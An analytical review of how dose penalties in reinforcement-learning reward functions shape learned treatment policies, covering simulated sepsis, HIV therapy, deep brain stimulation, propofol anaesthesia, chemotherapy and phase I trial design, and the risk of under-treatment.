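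Murphy and colleagues also trained a restricted version, which could use only combinations that occurred at least five times in the data, to prevent the program from learning from rare treatments that doctors had given in unusual circumstances. Because this rule deals with sparse data and not with toxicity, it keeps a toxic combination that doctors used often and removes a mild one that they used twice. The restricted program no longer relied on aldesleukin and instead favoured gemcitabine with tamoxifen, but it's unclear whether it had settled on a stable policy after a million simulated patients.

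Aldesleukin was not a good choice even by the simulator's own measure. The restricted program averaged 43.4 months at the start of training, slightly more than the aldesleukin policy averaged at the end of training. The restricted program finished at 45.5 months, and a simple rule that followed US treatment guidelines averaged 49.5. So the simulator's omission of toxicity only partly explains the strange policy. The program that learned it also failed to find better treatments available to it.

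The comparison with doctors is less reliable. Murphy and colleagues give mean survival under real care as 26.4 months, which matches the average number of monthly records per patient (5,931 divided by 225). But their summary of the same patients gives 1,141 days, or about 37 months.

A dose penalty would probably have reinforced this policy. The program chose drugs but not doses, so the closest equivalent is a fixed monthly penalty for each drug. The penalty would be λ points for aldesleukin alone and 2λ for carboplatin with paclitaxel, the doctors' most common first treatment. It could not have led the program to stop treatment, because the simulator required it to choose a drug whenever a patient needed treatment. Murphy and colleagues recommend adding a comprehensive model of toxicity.

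### Testing the assumption behind the penalty

If the L1 penalty is to represent the missing harm accurately, that harm must follow the formula

harm = λ × (sum of |aᵢ| over all drugs and all steps)

Under this formula, harm rises in proportion to the dose of each drug, every drug does the same harm per unit, and the combination and order of doses don't affect the total. The formula doesn't have to hold everywhere, as long as extra drug adds about λ points of harm per unit within the range of doses the policy is choosing between.

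If extra drug never reduces harm, a policy that never gives more of any drug than another policy at any step is at least as safe. But a penalty on total dose can also favour a policy that gives less of a mild drug and slightly more of a dangerous one.

**Thresholds.** In a trial of single injections of interleukin-12 in people with HIV, patients tolerated doses from 3 to 300 nanograms per kilogram well. At 1,000, four of the five who received the drug had severe adverse events. If a designer scores a severe event as 10 points of harm, the expected harm at the top dose is 8 points, and matching it requires a λ of 0.008 per nanogram. The penalty for 300 nanograms would then be 2.4 points, even though patients tolerated that dose well. A smaller λ would reduce that penalty but would penalise the dangerous dose too little.

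**Allergic reactions.** A very small amount of a drug can trigger an allergic reaction in someone already sensitive to it. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 1, a dose of 0.01 incurs a penalty of only 0.01 points, which does little to keep a policy from exposing a patient to another drug. The risk also varies among drugs with the same target. Among TNF blockers, infliximab, an antibody that is part mouse protein, is more likely than etanercept to provoke an immune reaction. The trial of the p55 fusion protein reported no immediate allergic reactions.

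**Cumulative toxicity.** The L1 penalty adds up over time, so it suits a drug whose damage grows in proportion to the total dose. Doxorubicin, which some of the ovarian cancer patients received, can damage the heart, and the risk climbs steeply once the lifetime dose is high. The last dose before heart failure may do far more harm than a first dose of the same size, but both receive the same penalty.

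Harm can also depend on the order of doses, as two trials of interleukin-12 showed. In the phase 1 trial, patients received a single test dose and, two weeks later, began cycles of five daily injections. Doses of up to 500 nanograms per kilogram had acceptable side effects. A phase 2 trial used the same daily dose but left out the test dose. Of its 17 patients, 12 needed hospital care and two died. The investigators found no difference in the drug or the patients to explain this. They concluded that the early test dose had protected patients by dampening the later release of interferon-gamma, and experiments in mice and monkeys confirmed the effect. If the test dose was the same size as the others, the safer schedule used six injections by the end of the first cycle and the deadlier one used five, so an L1 penalty would favour the deadlier schedule.

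**Interactions.** A 36-patient trial in alcoholic hepatitis, a severe liver inflammation, compared infliximab plus the steroid prednisolone with prednisolone alone. It stopped early because more patients on the combination had died. *Treatment of Decompensated Alcoholic Liver Disease* lists the combination as one possible reason for the additional deaths. It also suggests that the infliximab dose was high, that the patients were sicker, or that infliximab may not suit the disease. If the combination was the reason, the harm exceeded the sum of the two drugs' separate harms, and a penalty that adds up doses cannot represent that. With 12 drugs, there are 66 pairs that might interact.

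**Sudden withdrawal.** Stopping a drug always reduces the L1 penalty, however abruptly it happens. But patients who have taken steroids for weeks can become dangerously ill if they stop at once, because their adrenal glands no longer make enough cortisol. Larie and colleagues saw a similar harm in the simulated patients who died when treatment ended. Their simulator included the harm, so a reward could have accounted for it. If a simulator omits this harm, the penalty encourages the policy to stop when it should taper. The all-or-nothing schedules that an L1 penalty can produce would add to the danger.

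### One scale for 12 cytokines

The action scale in the 2018 sepsis study shows how arbitrary a unit of dose can be. Cutting a cytokine's signal by 90% costs 1 point per step, and so does adding 9 units to it. How large a change this makes depends on the level that the cell would have set without treatment:

| Untreated level | After full inhibition (a = −1) | After full augmentation (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
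| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

All six results have the same penalty. Augmentation raises the signal tenfold from an untreated level of 1, but by only 9% from a level of 100. Inhibition removes 0.9 units at a level of 1 and 90 units at 100. A full-strength action can therefore be drastic for one cytokine and minor for another, or for the same cytokine on a different day.

The scale has this form for practical reasons unrelated to toxicity. Cockrell and An made augmentation additive because repeated multiplication would quickly have pushed cytokine levels beyond plausible values. Petersen and colleagues then used powers of ten to make the range of actions symmetric around zero.

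The 2022 scale allows much stronger inhibition, down to 0.1% of the original signal. If the penalty applies to the action itself, as seems likely, it is about 0.9 points for cutting a signal by 90% and 1 point for cutting it by 99.9%. Blocking a cytokine almost completely is therefore penalised only slightly more than leaving a tenth of it, although that last tenth might protect the patient from a new infection.

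The penalty gives a policy choosing between drugs no information about which is more dangerous. Inhibiting interleukin-1 and augmenting interleukin-12 both incur a penalty of 1 point at full strength, so the policy would choose to augment interleukin-12 if that gave even a slightly better simulated outcome. In patients, interleukin-12 put 12 of 17 people in hospital, while the notable extra harm from blocking interleukin-1 with anakinra was anaemia.

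## How has dose been penalised in other treatments?

Researchers have also penalised dose in HIV treatment, brain stimulation, anaesthesia and chemotherapy. These policies control a few drugs or the current from an electrode, so their designers did not have to put 12 cytokines on one scale. Some designers penalise dose to save battery power rather than to limit side effects. Dose is a much better measure of battery use than of side effects, because the energy a device uses depends directly on the current it delivers.

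### HIV drugs

Patients with HIV usually take drugs from more than one class. Reverse transcriptase inhibitors stop the virus from copying its genes into a cell's DNA, and protease inhibitors stop new virus particles from maturing. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) explains that long-term use causes complications, so researchers looked for schedules that alternate periods on and off the drugs, called structured treatment interruption.

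Jung, Wehenkel and colleagues (2012), in *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies*, used the problem to test a planning algorithm. Every five days, for about four years, the policy gives a simulated patient both drugs, one of them or neither. The reward at each step is:

−0.1V + 10,000E − 20,000ε₁ − 20,000ε₂

V is the amount of free virus, E is the number of immune cells responding to it, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the doses of the reverse transcriptase inhibitor and the protease inhibitor. Each drug has a single available dose, 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. (The paper swaps these values for the combination, apparently by mistake.) Jung and colleagues cite side effects as the reason to minimise drug use.

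Farahmand and colleagues trace the patient model to Adams and colleagues' *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* (2004) and the reinforcement-learning version to Ernst and colleagues' *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (2006). Both papers squared the doses in the cost, so the linear cost is a change from the original.

Squaring matters less here than it would for a drug with adjustable doses. A squared penalty usually encourages long periods of low dosing, but this policy has no low doses to choose, so squaring only changes the fixed penalty for each drug. With a weight of 20,000, the penalty per step for the first drug is 14,000 points under the linear formula and 9,800 under the squared one. For the second drug, it is 6,000 or 1,800. The first drug's penalty is therefore 2.3 times the second's under the linear formula and 5.4 times under the squared one, but neither ratio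 comes from a comparison of their side effects.

Both versions of the cost are tiny beside the rest of the reward. Jung and colleagues' best policy had a return of 4.22 billion points. Giving both drugs at all 300 steps would subtract about one million points after discounting, or 0.02% of that return. The type of policy made a far larger difference. The best one simulates possible treatments before each choice, while a neural network trained with the same optimisation method reached only 0.88 billion. The penalty can determine the choice of treatment only when the drugs barely affect the infection, for instance once the immune system has the virus under control. Any earlier breaks in treatment probably come from the disease model, in which infected cells stimulate the immune response, which has a large weight in the reward.

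Doctors have since abandoned planned interruptions as routine treatment. The SMART trial, reported in 2006, assigned 5,472 patients either to continuous treatment or to breaks guided by their immune-cell counts. Those assigned to breaks were about 2.6 times as likely to develop an opportunistic disease or die. They also had more serious heart, kidney and liver disease, although researchers had hoped that less exposure to the drugs would reduce such complications. Guidelines now recommend starting treatment promptly and staying on it, and planned breaks are used mainly in closely monitored research on possible cures.

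In the trial, patients who took less of the drugs had more of the harm that the drug penalty was meant to prevent, which contradicts the assumption behind the penalty. The trial did not test a schedule computed from a patient model, so it can't show that every such schedule would fail. Reinforcement-learning researchers kept using the problem as a benchmark for years after the trial.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

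Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an implanted electrode. Most devices stimulate continuously at a fixed setting. This can slur speech and disturb walking, and it drains a battery that surgeons eventually have to replace. A policy could instead adjust the pulses to the state of the brain.

One hypothesis, still unproven, is that the symptoms arise when too many neurons fire in step. Krylov, Dylov and Rosenblum (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for suppression of collective activity in oscillatory ensembles*, trained policies to break up this rhythm in simulated populations of neurons. Their reward at each pulse is:

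−(X − X̄)² − β|A|

X is the average activity of all the neurons, and X̄ is its mean over the last 160 measurements, which span about one cycle of the rhythm. A is the strength of the pulse, from −1 to 1, and β is the penalty weight. The first term is close to zero when the neurons fire out of step, because their rhythms cancel in the average. The second term is an L1 penalty on a single action.

For neurons that fire regularly, Krylov and colleagues report that they could raise β to 2 "without any penalty" to suppression, and the rhythm's fluctuations shrank by a factor of about 66. For neurons that fire in irregular bursts, they lowered β to 0.01 and doubled the weight on the first term, which made the penalty on stimulation 400 times smaller relative to suppression. Fluctuations then shrank by a factor of about 21. They do not report results at other values of β, so we don't know at what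 value suppression starts to weaken for either kind of neuron. The same device could need very different weights in two patients, or in one patient as the disease changes.

With β at 2, the pulses were fairly strong at first and fell to about 0.02 within roughly 300 time units. The penalty may not have caused this drop, because once neurons have fallen out of step, small corrections are enough to keep them that way. A policy trained only to suppress the rhythm might also have used weak pulses. A run with β at zero would show whether the penalty was responsible, but the paper does not include one.

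*Reinforcement Learning Framework for Deep Brain Stimulation Study* (Krylov, Tachet and colleagues, 2020) used the same reward with β set to 2. Its stated aims were to disturb the brain as little as possible and to deliver less energy. The learned policy suppressed the rhythm with pulses that averaged less than 0.01 in strength, and it left the individual neurons active. Constant stimulation needed more than 0.06 and suppressed the rhythm by silencing the neurons.

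Krylov and colleagues then restricted the trained policy to every fifth pulse. Suppression was weaker but still fairly good, and the total energy fell. The penalised policy had therefore been using more stimulation than the minimum a patient might find acceptable. Training with a higher β, or with the option of longer gaps between pulses, might have brought it down to that minimum.

### Saving energy only after the signal falls

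Two designs from 2026 reward a policy for reducing brain activity in the beta band (roughly 13 to 35 cycles per second), which doctors can measure through an implant. In Parkinson's disease, this activity is unusually strong in parts of the brain that control movement. The two designs account for saved energy differently.

Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, set a threshold P* for the strength of the signal, P. (Their band starts lower, at 7 cycles per second.) The reward, slightly rearranged, is:

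−κ(P − P*), if P is above P*

r × [1 − α × min(E/E_max, 1)], otherwise

E measures the stimulation current, and the constant E_max scales it to between 0 and 1. The constant r is the reward for suppressing the signal, κ sets the penalty for failing to suppress it, and α sets how much of r depends on saving energy.

Saving energy earns nothing while the signal is above the threshold P*, but once the signal is below it, even the strongest stimulation earns r(1 − α), which is positive if α is less than 1. If stimulation can bring the signal below P*, the policy therefore always earns more at that step by stimulating than by leaving the patient untreated. An ordinary dose penalty doesn't guarantee this, and in simulated sepsis the penalties for a long treatment could add up to more than the reward for a cure. A disadvantage of the threshold is that suppressing the signal further earns nothing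 extra, so P* has to be clinically sound.

In a simulated rat brain that alternated between healthy and parkinsonian states, the learned policy delivered 80.0% less charge than continuous stimulation. A simpler controller, which switches stimulation on and off as the signal crosses two limits, delivered 57.0% less. During the parkinsonian periods, the learned policy kept the signal 85.9% below its untreated level. These figures come from a single run.

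The policy's settings suggest that the saving came from delivering less charge per second, which is less impressive than pausing in healthy periods. The policy used 180 pulses a second, each lasting 0.06 milliseconds, at 200 to 230 microamperes. The continuous treatment used 130 pulses a second, each lasting 0.3 milliseconds, at 300 microamperes. Multiplying the three numbers gives the charge per second, which is 79% to 82% lower at the learned settings. That accounts for the entire saving, so the policy can hardly have paused in the healthy periods, when pausing would have earned the highest reward.

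Most of the saving comes from shorter pulses, because the higher frequency and the lower current nearly cancel out. A doctor could program short pulses into an ordinary device. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen and colleagues estimate battery life using a clinical setting with pulses of 0.09 milliseconds. If the continuous treatment had used pulses of that length, with the same frequency and current, the saving would have been about a third. They acknowledge that a better-tuned on-off controller would also narrow the gap.

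Nguyen and colleagues trained two other kinds of neural network with the same reward. One turned the current down to its minimum, delivering 94.8% less charge than continuous stimulation and leaving the signal untreated. The other held every setting at its maximum and used about 50% more charge. The reward did not favour either result, so both were failures of training. But the network that stopped treating the patient would have ranked best on total charge alone.

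They conclude that including energy in the reward leads a policy to low-energy strategies that it would miss with a standard reward. Their main comparisons don't test this claim, because they change the network and keep the reward fixed. Retraining with α set to zero would test it.

### Rewarding time without stimulation

Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, used a simpler method called a bandit algorithm. It tries each of 31 combinations of frequency and current for a second at a time, discards the worst and gradually settles on the best. The reward is:

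−0.7P + 0.1Z − 0.2E

P is the strength of the beta signal and E is the average current, each scaled from 0 to 1. Z is 1 whenever no current flows and 0 otherwise. Gupta and colleagues include Z because doctors generally consider longer periods without stimulation safer. They include E to save battery power and to avoid stimulating the brain more than necessary.

In this reward, saved energy can make up for a stronger disease signal. If Z is ignored, raising the current from zero to its maximum lowers the reward by 0.2 points, so the increase is worthwhile only if it lowers P by more than about 0.29. Nguyen and colleagues' threshold rules out this trade-off while the signal is too high.

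The term for rest does not quite match its purpose, because a moment without current adds the same number of points whether it falls in a long break or in the gap between two pulses. Each pulse lasts 0.3 milliseconds, so the current is off about 95% of the time at the highest frequency and 98% at the lowest non-zero setting. Unless the scaling stretches this range, the two settings differ by only about 0.004 points.

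The energy term, E, favours weak, frequent pulses over strong pulses with longer gaps, because it is the root mean square of the current. Halving the strength of the pulses halves E, but halving their number lowers it by only 29%. An L1 penalty on the current would fall by half in both cases.

The algorithm settled on weak, frequent pulses, at 155 per second and 1,000 microamperes per square centimetre, compared with 130 per second and 2,500 for a typical fixed setting. The root-mean-square current was 56% lower than with the fixed setting, and the beta signal was also lower. But 1,000 was the weakest non-zero current available, so a weaker one might have been enough. The simulation results compare algorithms under the same three weights, so the contribution of Z and E is unknown.

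### Propofol during surgery

Propofol keeps patients unconscious during an operation. Too little can leave a patient aware of the surgery, while too much can lower blood pressure dangerously and slow recovery. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, trained a policy to set propofol's infusion rate from the records of 1,293 operations at a hospital in China. They wanted the lowest dose that would keep the patient's vital signs in range.

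The main part of the reward depends on mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The policy earns 1 point if the pressure is within 15% of its target and 0.5 if it is between 15% and 30% away, and it loses 1 point if the pressure is further off. The dose penalty is:

−(|MAP − MAP*| / MAP*) × a

MAP* is the target, and a is the infusion rate as a fraction of the highest rate in the data. The factor in brackets is the relative error in blood pressure, so the penalty for a given dose changes from minute to minute.

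Cai and colleagues explain that they did not want the policy to be too cautious with propofol when blood pressure was far from its target. It should economise only when the pressure was close. The formula has the opposite effect, as the penalty for an infusion at half the maximum rate shows:

| Error in blood pressure | Points for blood pressure | Dose penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | +1 | 0.05 |
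| 20% | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| 40% | −1 | 0.20 |

When the pressure is exactly on target, propofol carries no penalty, so there is no immediate incentive to use less. The penalty per unit grows as the pressure moves further from the target. Replacing the error with 1 minus the error would be one way to get the intended behaviour.

The formula's higher penalty is reasonable when blood pressure is too low, because propofol lowers it further. When the pressure is too high, perhaps because the anaesthesia is too light, the patient may need more propofol, but the penalty discourages it just as strongly. The formula also partly penalises poor control of blood pressure. A smaller error reduces the penalty on all later doses, so the policy has a second reason to correct the pressure.

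More seriously, the reward omits any measure of consciousness. A dose that left the patient's blood pressure normal but allowed the patient to wake would score well. No choice of penalty size would make the return reflect this kind of under-treatment.

The learned policy recommended an average of 3.72 mg of propofol per kilogram of body weight per hour, 5% less than the 3.92 mg the anaesthetists had given. For a 70 kg patient, the difference is about 14 mg an hour. Cai and colleagues note that two experienced anaesthetists can differ by 1 mg/kg/h over the same case, which is five times the difference between the policy and the anaesthetists.

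These averages show that the policy would have recommended slightly less drug in the recorded situations. No patient received the recommended doses, so the averages can't show whether blood pressure or unconsciousness would have stayed the same. They also can't show that the penalty caused the reduction, because Cai and colleagues do not report a policy trained without the penalty. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which discourages choices that are rare in the records, and added a constraint that keeps recommendations close to the anaesthetists' doses. Both limit how far any penalty could move the average.

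A policy can use less propofol than a standard automatic controller even without a dose penalty. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) rewarded a policy only for keeping simulated patients close to a target level of unconsciousness. It used an average of 2,430 mg per case, compared with 2,457 mg for the controller, and its typical error was half as large. The difference in dose is only 1%, and the policy used slightly more drug than the controller once patients were asleep. But more accurate control can reduce waste, which could also explain Cai and colleagues' 5% reduction.

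### Chemotherapy for brain tumours

The clearest evidence that a penalty reduces dose comes from cancer research. Yauney and Shah (2018) simulated trials of temozolomide and of a three-drug combination of procarbazine, lomustine and vincristine in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing*. According to the trade site DOTmed, their program decides at each planned dosing time whether to treat and, if so, whether to give a full or partial dose. A separate model predicts how the tumour will respond.

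An action-derived reward is one calculated from the program's choice instead of from what happens to the patient. Here it takes the form of a penalty for dosing, set against a reward for shrinking the tumour:

reward = tumour term − dose penalty

The first term depends on the predicted change in the tumour, and the second on the treatment chosen. Yauney and Shah describe action-derived rewards as partial proxies for outcomes and say they are the first to use them this way. But the drug penalties in the HIV reward, which is more than a decade older, were also calculated from the action. Shah told MIT News that the aim was to shrink tumours without causing overwhelming sickness and harmful side effects.

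Yauney and Shah varied the penalty, which none of the other studies did in their published comparisons. With no dose penalty, the program designed nearly the same regimens as human experts did, according to MIT Media Lab's *Artificial intelligence model learns from patient data*. With a small or a large penalty, it gave substantially fewer and weaker doses, and tumours still shrank. The results were similar whether the program planned for each patient separately or for a whole group.

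If the program could only give, reduce or skip doses planned in an existing regimen, then the experts' regimen was also the maximum. Without a penalty on dose, the program would be expected to choose that maximum whenever more drug shrinks the tumour further. Its match with the experts is therefore weak evidence that it had learned their judgement, but it is a useful baseline. The dose fell when the penalty was added, probably because of the penalty.

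The response model predicts tumour size, and toxicity enters the comparison only through the assumption that fewer and smaller doses are safer, so the comparison does not show that patients would have been less sick. That assumption is more plausible for chemotherapy, whose common side effects often worsen with dose, than it was for the cytokine drugs. The finding that tumours still shrank does not mean that they shrank as much as they would have at full dose.

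The table lists the penalties and whether each study reported an ablation:

| Treatment | Form of the penalty | Purpose | Ablation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs (Jung and colleagues) | Linear in the dose of each drug class; squared in the original papers | Side effects | No |
| Brain stimulation (Krylov and colleagues) | Absolute strength of each pulse | Gentler stimulation, energy | No |
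| Brain stimulation (Nguyen and colleagues) | Average current, only when the disease signal is below a threshold | Mainly energy | None in the main results |
| Brain stimulation (Gupta and colleagues) | Average current, with a bonus for time without current | Energy, safety | None in the simulation results |
| Propofol (Cai and colleagues) | Dose multiplied by the relative error in blood pressure | Side effects, cost | No |
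| Chemotherapy (Yauney and Shah) | Penalty on the frequency and size of doses | Side effects | Yes, with no penalty, a small one and a large one |

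## What does the penalty cost in patient outcomes?

A dose penalty harms patients when it leads to under-treatment. Of the learned dosing policies described so far, only Yauney and Shah's chemotherapy policy was tested in an ablation of the penalty, which measured tumour size, not survival. The most complete figures come from simulated cancer trials in which the penalty applied to toxic events.

### Penalising toxic events in phase I trials

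A phase I trial looks for a new cancer drug's maximum tolerated dose, the dose whose risk of a serious side effect comes closest to a target, here 25% or 30%, without exceeding it. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Shijie Yuan trained a policy to run such trials. After each group of three simulated patients, the policy moves up one dose level, stays or moves down. Moving down from the lowest level stops the trial without recommending a dose. If the trial runs to its planned size of 24 to 60 patients, a fixed statistical rule picks the dose.

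The policy earns 1 point for a correct final recommendation and loses 1 for a wrong one. It also loses 0.05 points for each dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to count against the dose. Since right and wrong recommendations differ by 2 points, avoiding one toxicity offsets a loss of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy.

Yuan then set the penalty to zero and trained the policy again. Each version had five training runs at each of two learning rates, which control how much each update changes the network. The ranges below run from one learning rate's average to the other's:

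| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a correct answer | 56.1–56.8% | 59.5–60.5% |
| Toxic events per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 |
| Patients given an unsafe dose | 18–19% | 32–36% |
| Trials stopped wrongly | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% |

The penalty prevented two or three toxic events per trial and lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points for each event avoided, within the 2.5 that the reward allows. Of the outcomes here, the wrongful stops most closely resemble under-treatment. In those trials an acceptable dose existed, but the policy stopped testing the drug before finding it, so future patients might never receive it.

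This penalty applies to observed harm, not to dose, so a high dose that harms nobody incurs no penalty. The experiment therefore measures how much benefit patients lose through caution when the simulator includes the harm and the reward counts it correctly. A dose penalty would probably do worse, because in a trial of a mild drug the highest dose may be the right one, and the penalty would make the policy less likely to reach it.

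The penalised policy also became more cautious relative to standard trial designs as the number of dose levels rose. This is probably because trials with more levels enrol more patients, so penalties can add up to more, while the final answer is still worth 1 point. If a quarter of patients have a toxic event, the penalty totals 0.3 points in a trial of 24 and 0.75 in a trial of 60. The same penalty weight therefore has more effect in a longer trial, as it did in longer courses of sepsis treatment.

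The penalised policy's accuracy also varied by chance between training runs, ranging from 53.8% to 58.1% across five runs at one learning rate. With only one run, a researcher could have estimated the loss of accuracy at anywhere from about one to six points.

### Training that gets stuck at no treatment

In Yuan's trials, the policy traded some accuracy for less toxicity, as its reward specified. A dose penalty can also stop a policy from learning to treat, even when treating would earn more reward. Engelhardt (2019) encountered this problem in *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution*, using simulated bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Every four hours, for up to seven days, the policy chose a dose based on how many bacteria of each type were present. Treatment succeeded if it killed them all.

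The reward for a success already fell in proportion to the total dose. Engelhardt found that this was not enough to teach the policy to use low doses, and added a penalty at every decision:

step reward = shaping term − w × (dose / maximum dose)²

The weight w was 16 for the first-line drug and 48 for a drug that doctors prefer to reserve. The penalty is squared, unlike the L1 form. The shaping term is potential-based, like the damage term in the 2018 sepsis reward, but it follows the bacteria's growth rate instead of tissue damage.

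Suppose that early in training the policy gives too little drug. The bacteria multiply until they run out of resources, then level off. The infection is now as bad as it can get, but growth is close to zero, and because the shaping term responds only to changes in growth, it gives almost no signal that anything is wrong. The dose penalty still rewards every further cut, so the dose drifts down to around zero while the bacteria stay at their maximum.

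The model's growth equation makes the trap harder to leave:

change in population = (birth rate − death rate) × population × (1 − population / limit)

The drug lowers the birth rate, but the last factor is nearly zero when the population is close to its limit, so the drug has little effect there. With a death rate of 0.2 per hour and a dose that stops all cell division, a small population halves in about 3.5 hours, while a population at 99% of the limit takes about 23 hours, or six decisions. A policy that gives one larger dose therefore incurs the penalty at once and gets hardly any immediate benefit. The reward for failure at the end of the week does little to favour larger doses either, because doses that are far too low all leave about the same number of bacteria.

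Engelhardt describes the no-drug policy as suboptimal under the reward, so the program failed to find a better policy. This is a different problem from setting λ so high that letting a patient die earns the higher return. An L1 penalty might make the better policy harder to find, because its push towards zero doesn't weaken at small doses the way a squared penalty's does.

To remedy this, Engelhardt divided the step penalty by 20 whenever the bacteria exceeded their initial population by more than 0.01%. With w = 16, the penalty for half the maximum dose is 4 points while the infection is under control and 0.2 points while it is growing. This change made training more stable and less sensitive to the exact value of w. Nguyen and colleagues later applied a similar principle to brain stimulation, rewarding energy savings only once the disease signal is low.

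The trained policies cleared the infection in all 1,000 test cases, both with one drug and with two. They gave a low dose by default, raised it when resistant bacteria appeared and lowered it again afterwards. The one-drug policy still succeeded every time when mutations were 100,000 times as frequent as in training. The two-drug policy kept working when mutations were up to 1,000 times as frequent, but its success rate fell to 47% at 10,000 times.

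Engelhardt did not train a policy without the penalty, but the course of training gives some idea of the penalty's effect. Early on, the one-drug policy gave doses so high that no treatment failed. The doses then fell, with occasional failures, and the final policy used less drug and still cured every test case. In this simulator, a dose penalty with a safeguard reduced the dose without any measured loss of cures. The simulator doesn't include an immune system or toxicity, so it can't show whether patients would have been better off.

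Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, found policies that under-treat even though a cure carried a very large reward. They simulated a tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, and counted a patient as cured if the tumour stayed below 5% of its maximum size for 200 days in a row, with resistant cells in the minority. Under their reference schedule, which they built from optimal control theory, patients go untreated until few resistant cells remain, receive the full dose while toxicity allows, and then stay on a quarter of the full dose. This schedule cured all 30 simulated patients.

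Dimitrov and Spigler trained one policy from scratch, and it cured no patients. It gave almost no treatment, and the sensitive cells stayed at about 82% of the tumour's maximum size. They also trained a network to copy the reference schedule. The copy cured every patient, but when they trained it further with reinforcement learning, its cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates. It then gave a low dose from the first day and kept the tumour at around 30% of its maximum size for the full 700 days.

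The reward included a drug penalty, but Dimitrov and Spigler attribute the under-treatment to the critic, the network that estimates future reward. In 96% of states along the curative schedule, the critic assigned a higher value to the under-treating policy's dose than to the reference dose. The reward gave 10,000 points for a cure and subtracted 500 for a failure. The demonstrations averaged about 316 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a cure at that distance is still worth about 7,300 points. This strong incentive to cure supports their explanation. But they never trained without the drug penalty, so it may have contributed to the critic's errors.

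Comparison with the reference schedule revealed the failure. Constant full doses and a simple on-off schedule also cured nobody in this model, so a policy that held the tumour steady for two years would have looked like a success if compared only with them.

### Removing drugs from a trained sepsis policy

Pettit and colleagues approached restraint from the other end. They trained a sepsis policy on the IIRABM first and simplified it afterwards, so that doctors could read it and would have fewer drugs to give. Their version of the simulator represents patients with weak immune responses, and the policy adjusts 11 cytokines and related molecules every 12 hours. They measured mortality after each stage in 100 types of patient, with three runs of each:

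| Stage | Mortality |
|---|---|
| No cytokine treatment | 55.7% |
| Neural network adjusts all 11 drugs | 10.3% |
| Some drugs fixed at full strength | 37.0% |
| Short formulas replace the network for the other drugs | 33.0% |
| Six drugs removed | 29.0% |

The final policy lets nearly three times as many patients die as the original network, and it would be easy to conclude that patients needed the missing drugs. The stages show otherwise. Mortality rose by 27 percentage points when Pettit and colleagues stopped the network from adjusting some of the drugs and held each of them at maximum inhibition or maximum augmentation. It did not rise when they then removed six drugs altogether. (The fall from 33% to 29% is small enough to be chance in 300 runs.)

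The researchers meant to fix a drug's dose only where doing so was safe. They tried each drug at its two extremes and kept the change if performance stayed within 5% of normal. But if each test started from the policy as already simplified, nine successive losses of 5% would cut survival from 89.7% to about 57%. Measured survival after this stage was 63%. The first stage also never tried a dose of zero, so a drug the policy could have done without might end up at full strength.

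The final policy gives three drugs at constant full strength and varies two, TNF and interleukin-8, by formula. Its L1 norm is at most 5 per decision, compared with up to 11 when all the drugs are in use. In this case, cutting the maximum dose by more than half did no additional harm. But Pettit and colleagues removed the drugs from a policy that had already lost most of its ability to adapt. Six drugs that are useless at a fixed maximum might be valuable when a network adjusts them to the patient. Testing this would require removing drugs from the original network, or training a new one with a dose penalty, and comparing the result with 10.3%.

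The experiment suggests that the timing of doses can matter more than their total. A penalty may lead to few extra deaths if the policy can still adjust doses to the patient's condition, but it could lead to many if it pushes the policy into a rigid schedule.

### Too little drug for the sickest patients

Policies trained on hospital records can under-treat even without an explicit dose penalty. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022) report in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* that several earlier sepsis policies recommended the smallest doses for the patients with the most severe organ failure. They trained their own policy on 19,633 patients' records to set doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Their reward used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that rises as organs fail.

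They trace the problem to a lack of data. Doctors seldom give very sick patients almost no drug, so the records contain few examples of what happens when they do, and an algorithm can greatly overestimate how well those patients would fare. The SOFA score may also contribute. In its standard version, untreated low blood pressure adds 1 point, while treatment with noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, adds 3 or 4. Their reward subtracts 0.2 for each point by which the score rises, so starting the drug would immediately lower the reward by 0.4 to 0.6, even if the drug was saving the patient. A reward built on this score can therefore contain a hidden dose penalty.

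Huang and colleagues added a penalty that works in the opposite direction for these patients. It enters the training of the policy network, which maximises

estimated return − w × (doctor's dose − recommended dose)²

Suppose a doctor gave a very sick patient 0.8 of the maximum dose. The penalty would be 0.49w for recommending 0.1 and zero for recommending 0.8. For a patient who received 0.1, a low dose would have the smaller penalty. This term therefore moves recommendations towards the doses doctors give, which are usually higher for the sickest patients, whereas an ordinary dose penalty moves every recommendation towards zero.

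The formula compares the policy's next recommended dose with the dose the doctor is giving now. Huang and colleagues chose this delay partly to keep the policy from merely copying doctors, and partly because sudden changes in a vasopressor are dangerous. With the new term, recommended doses rose with the SOFA score, much as the doctors' did. The policy still recommended large vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them, and it recommended more fluid.

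No one knows whether patients would have done better, and the usual retrospective tests can't show it. When Huang and colleagues estimated returns from the records, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored slightly higher than their own policy and the doctors' decisions. They attribute this to the same overestimation of rare choices. A researcher who used that estimate to choose a penalty weight could keep raising the weight, and the estimate would keep improving, until the policy stopped treating patients.

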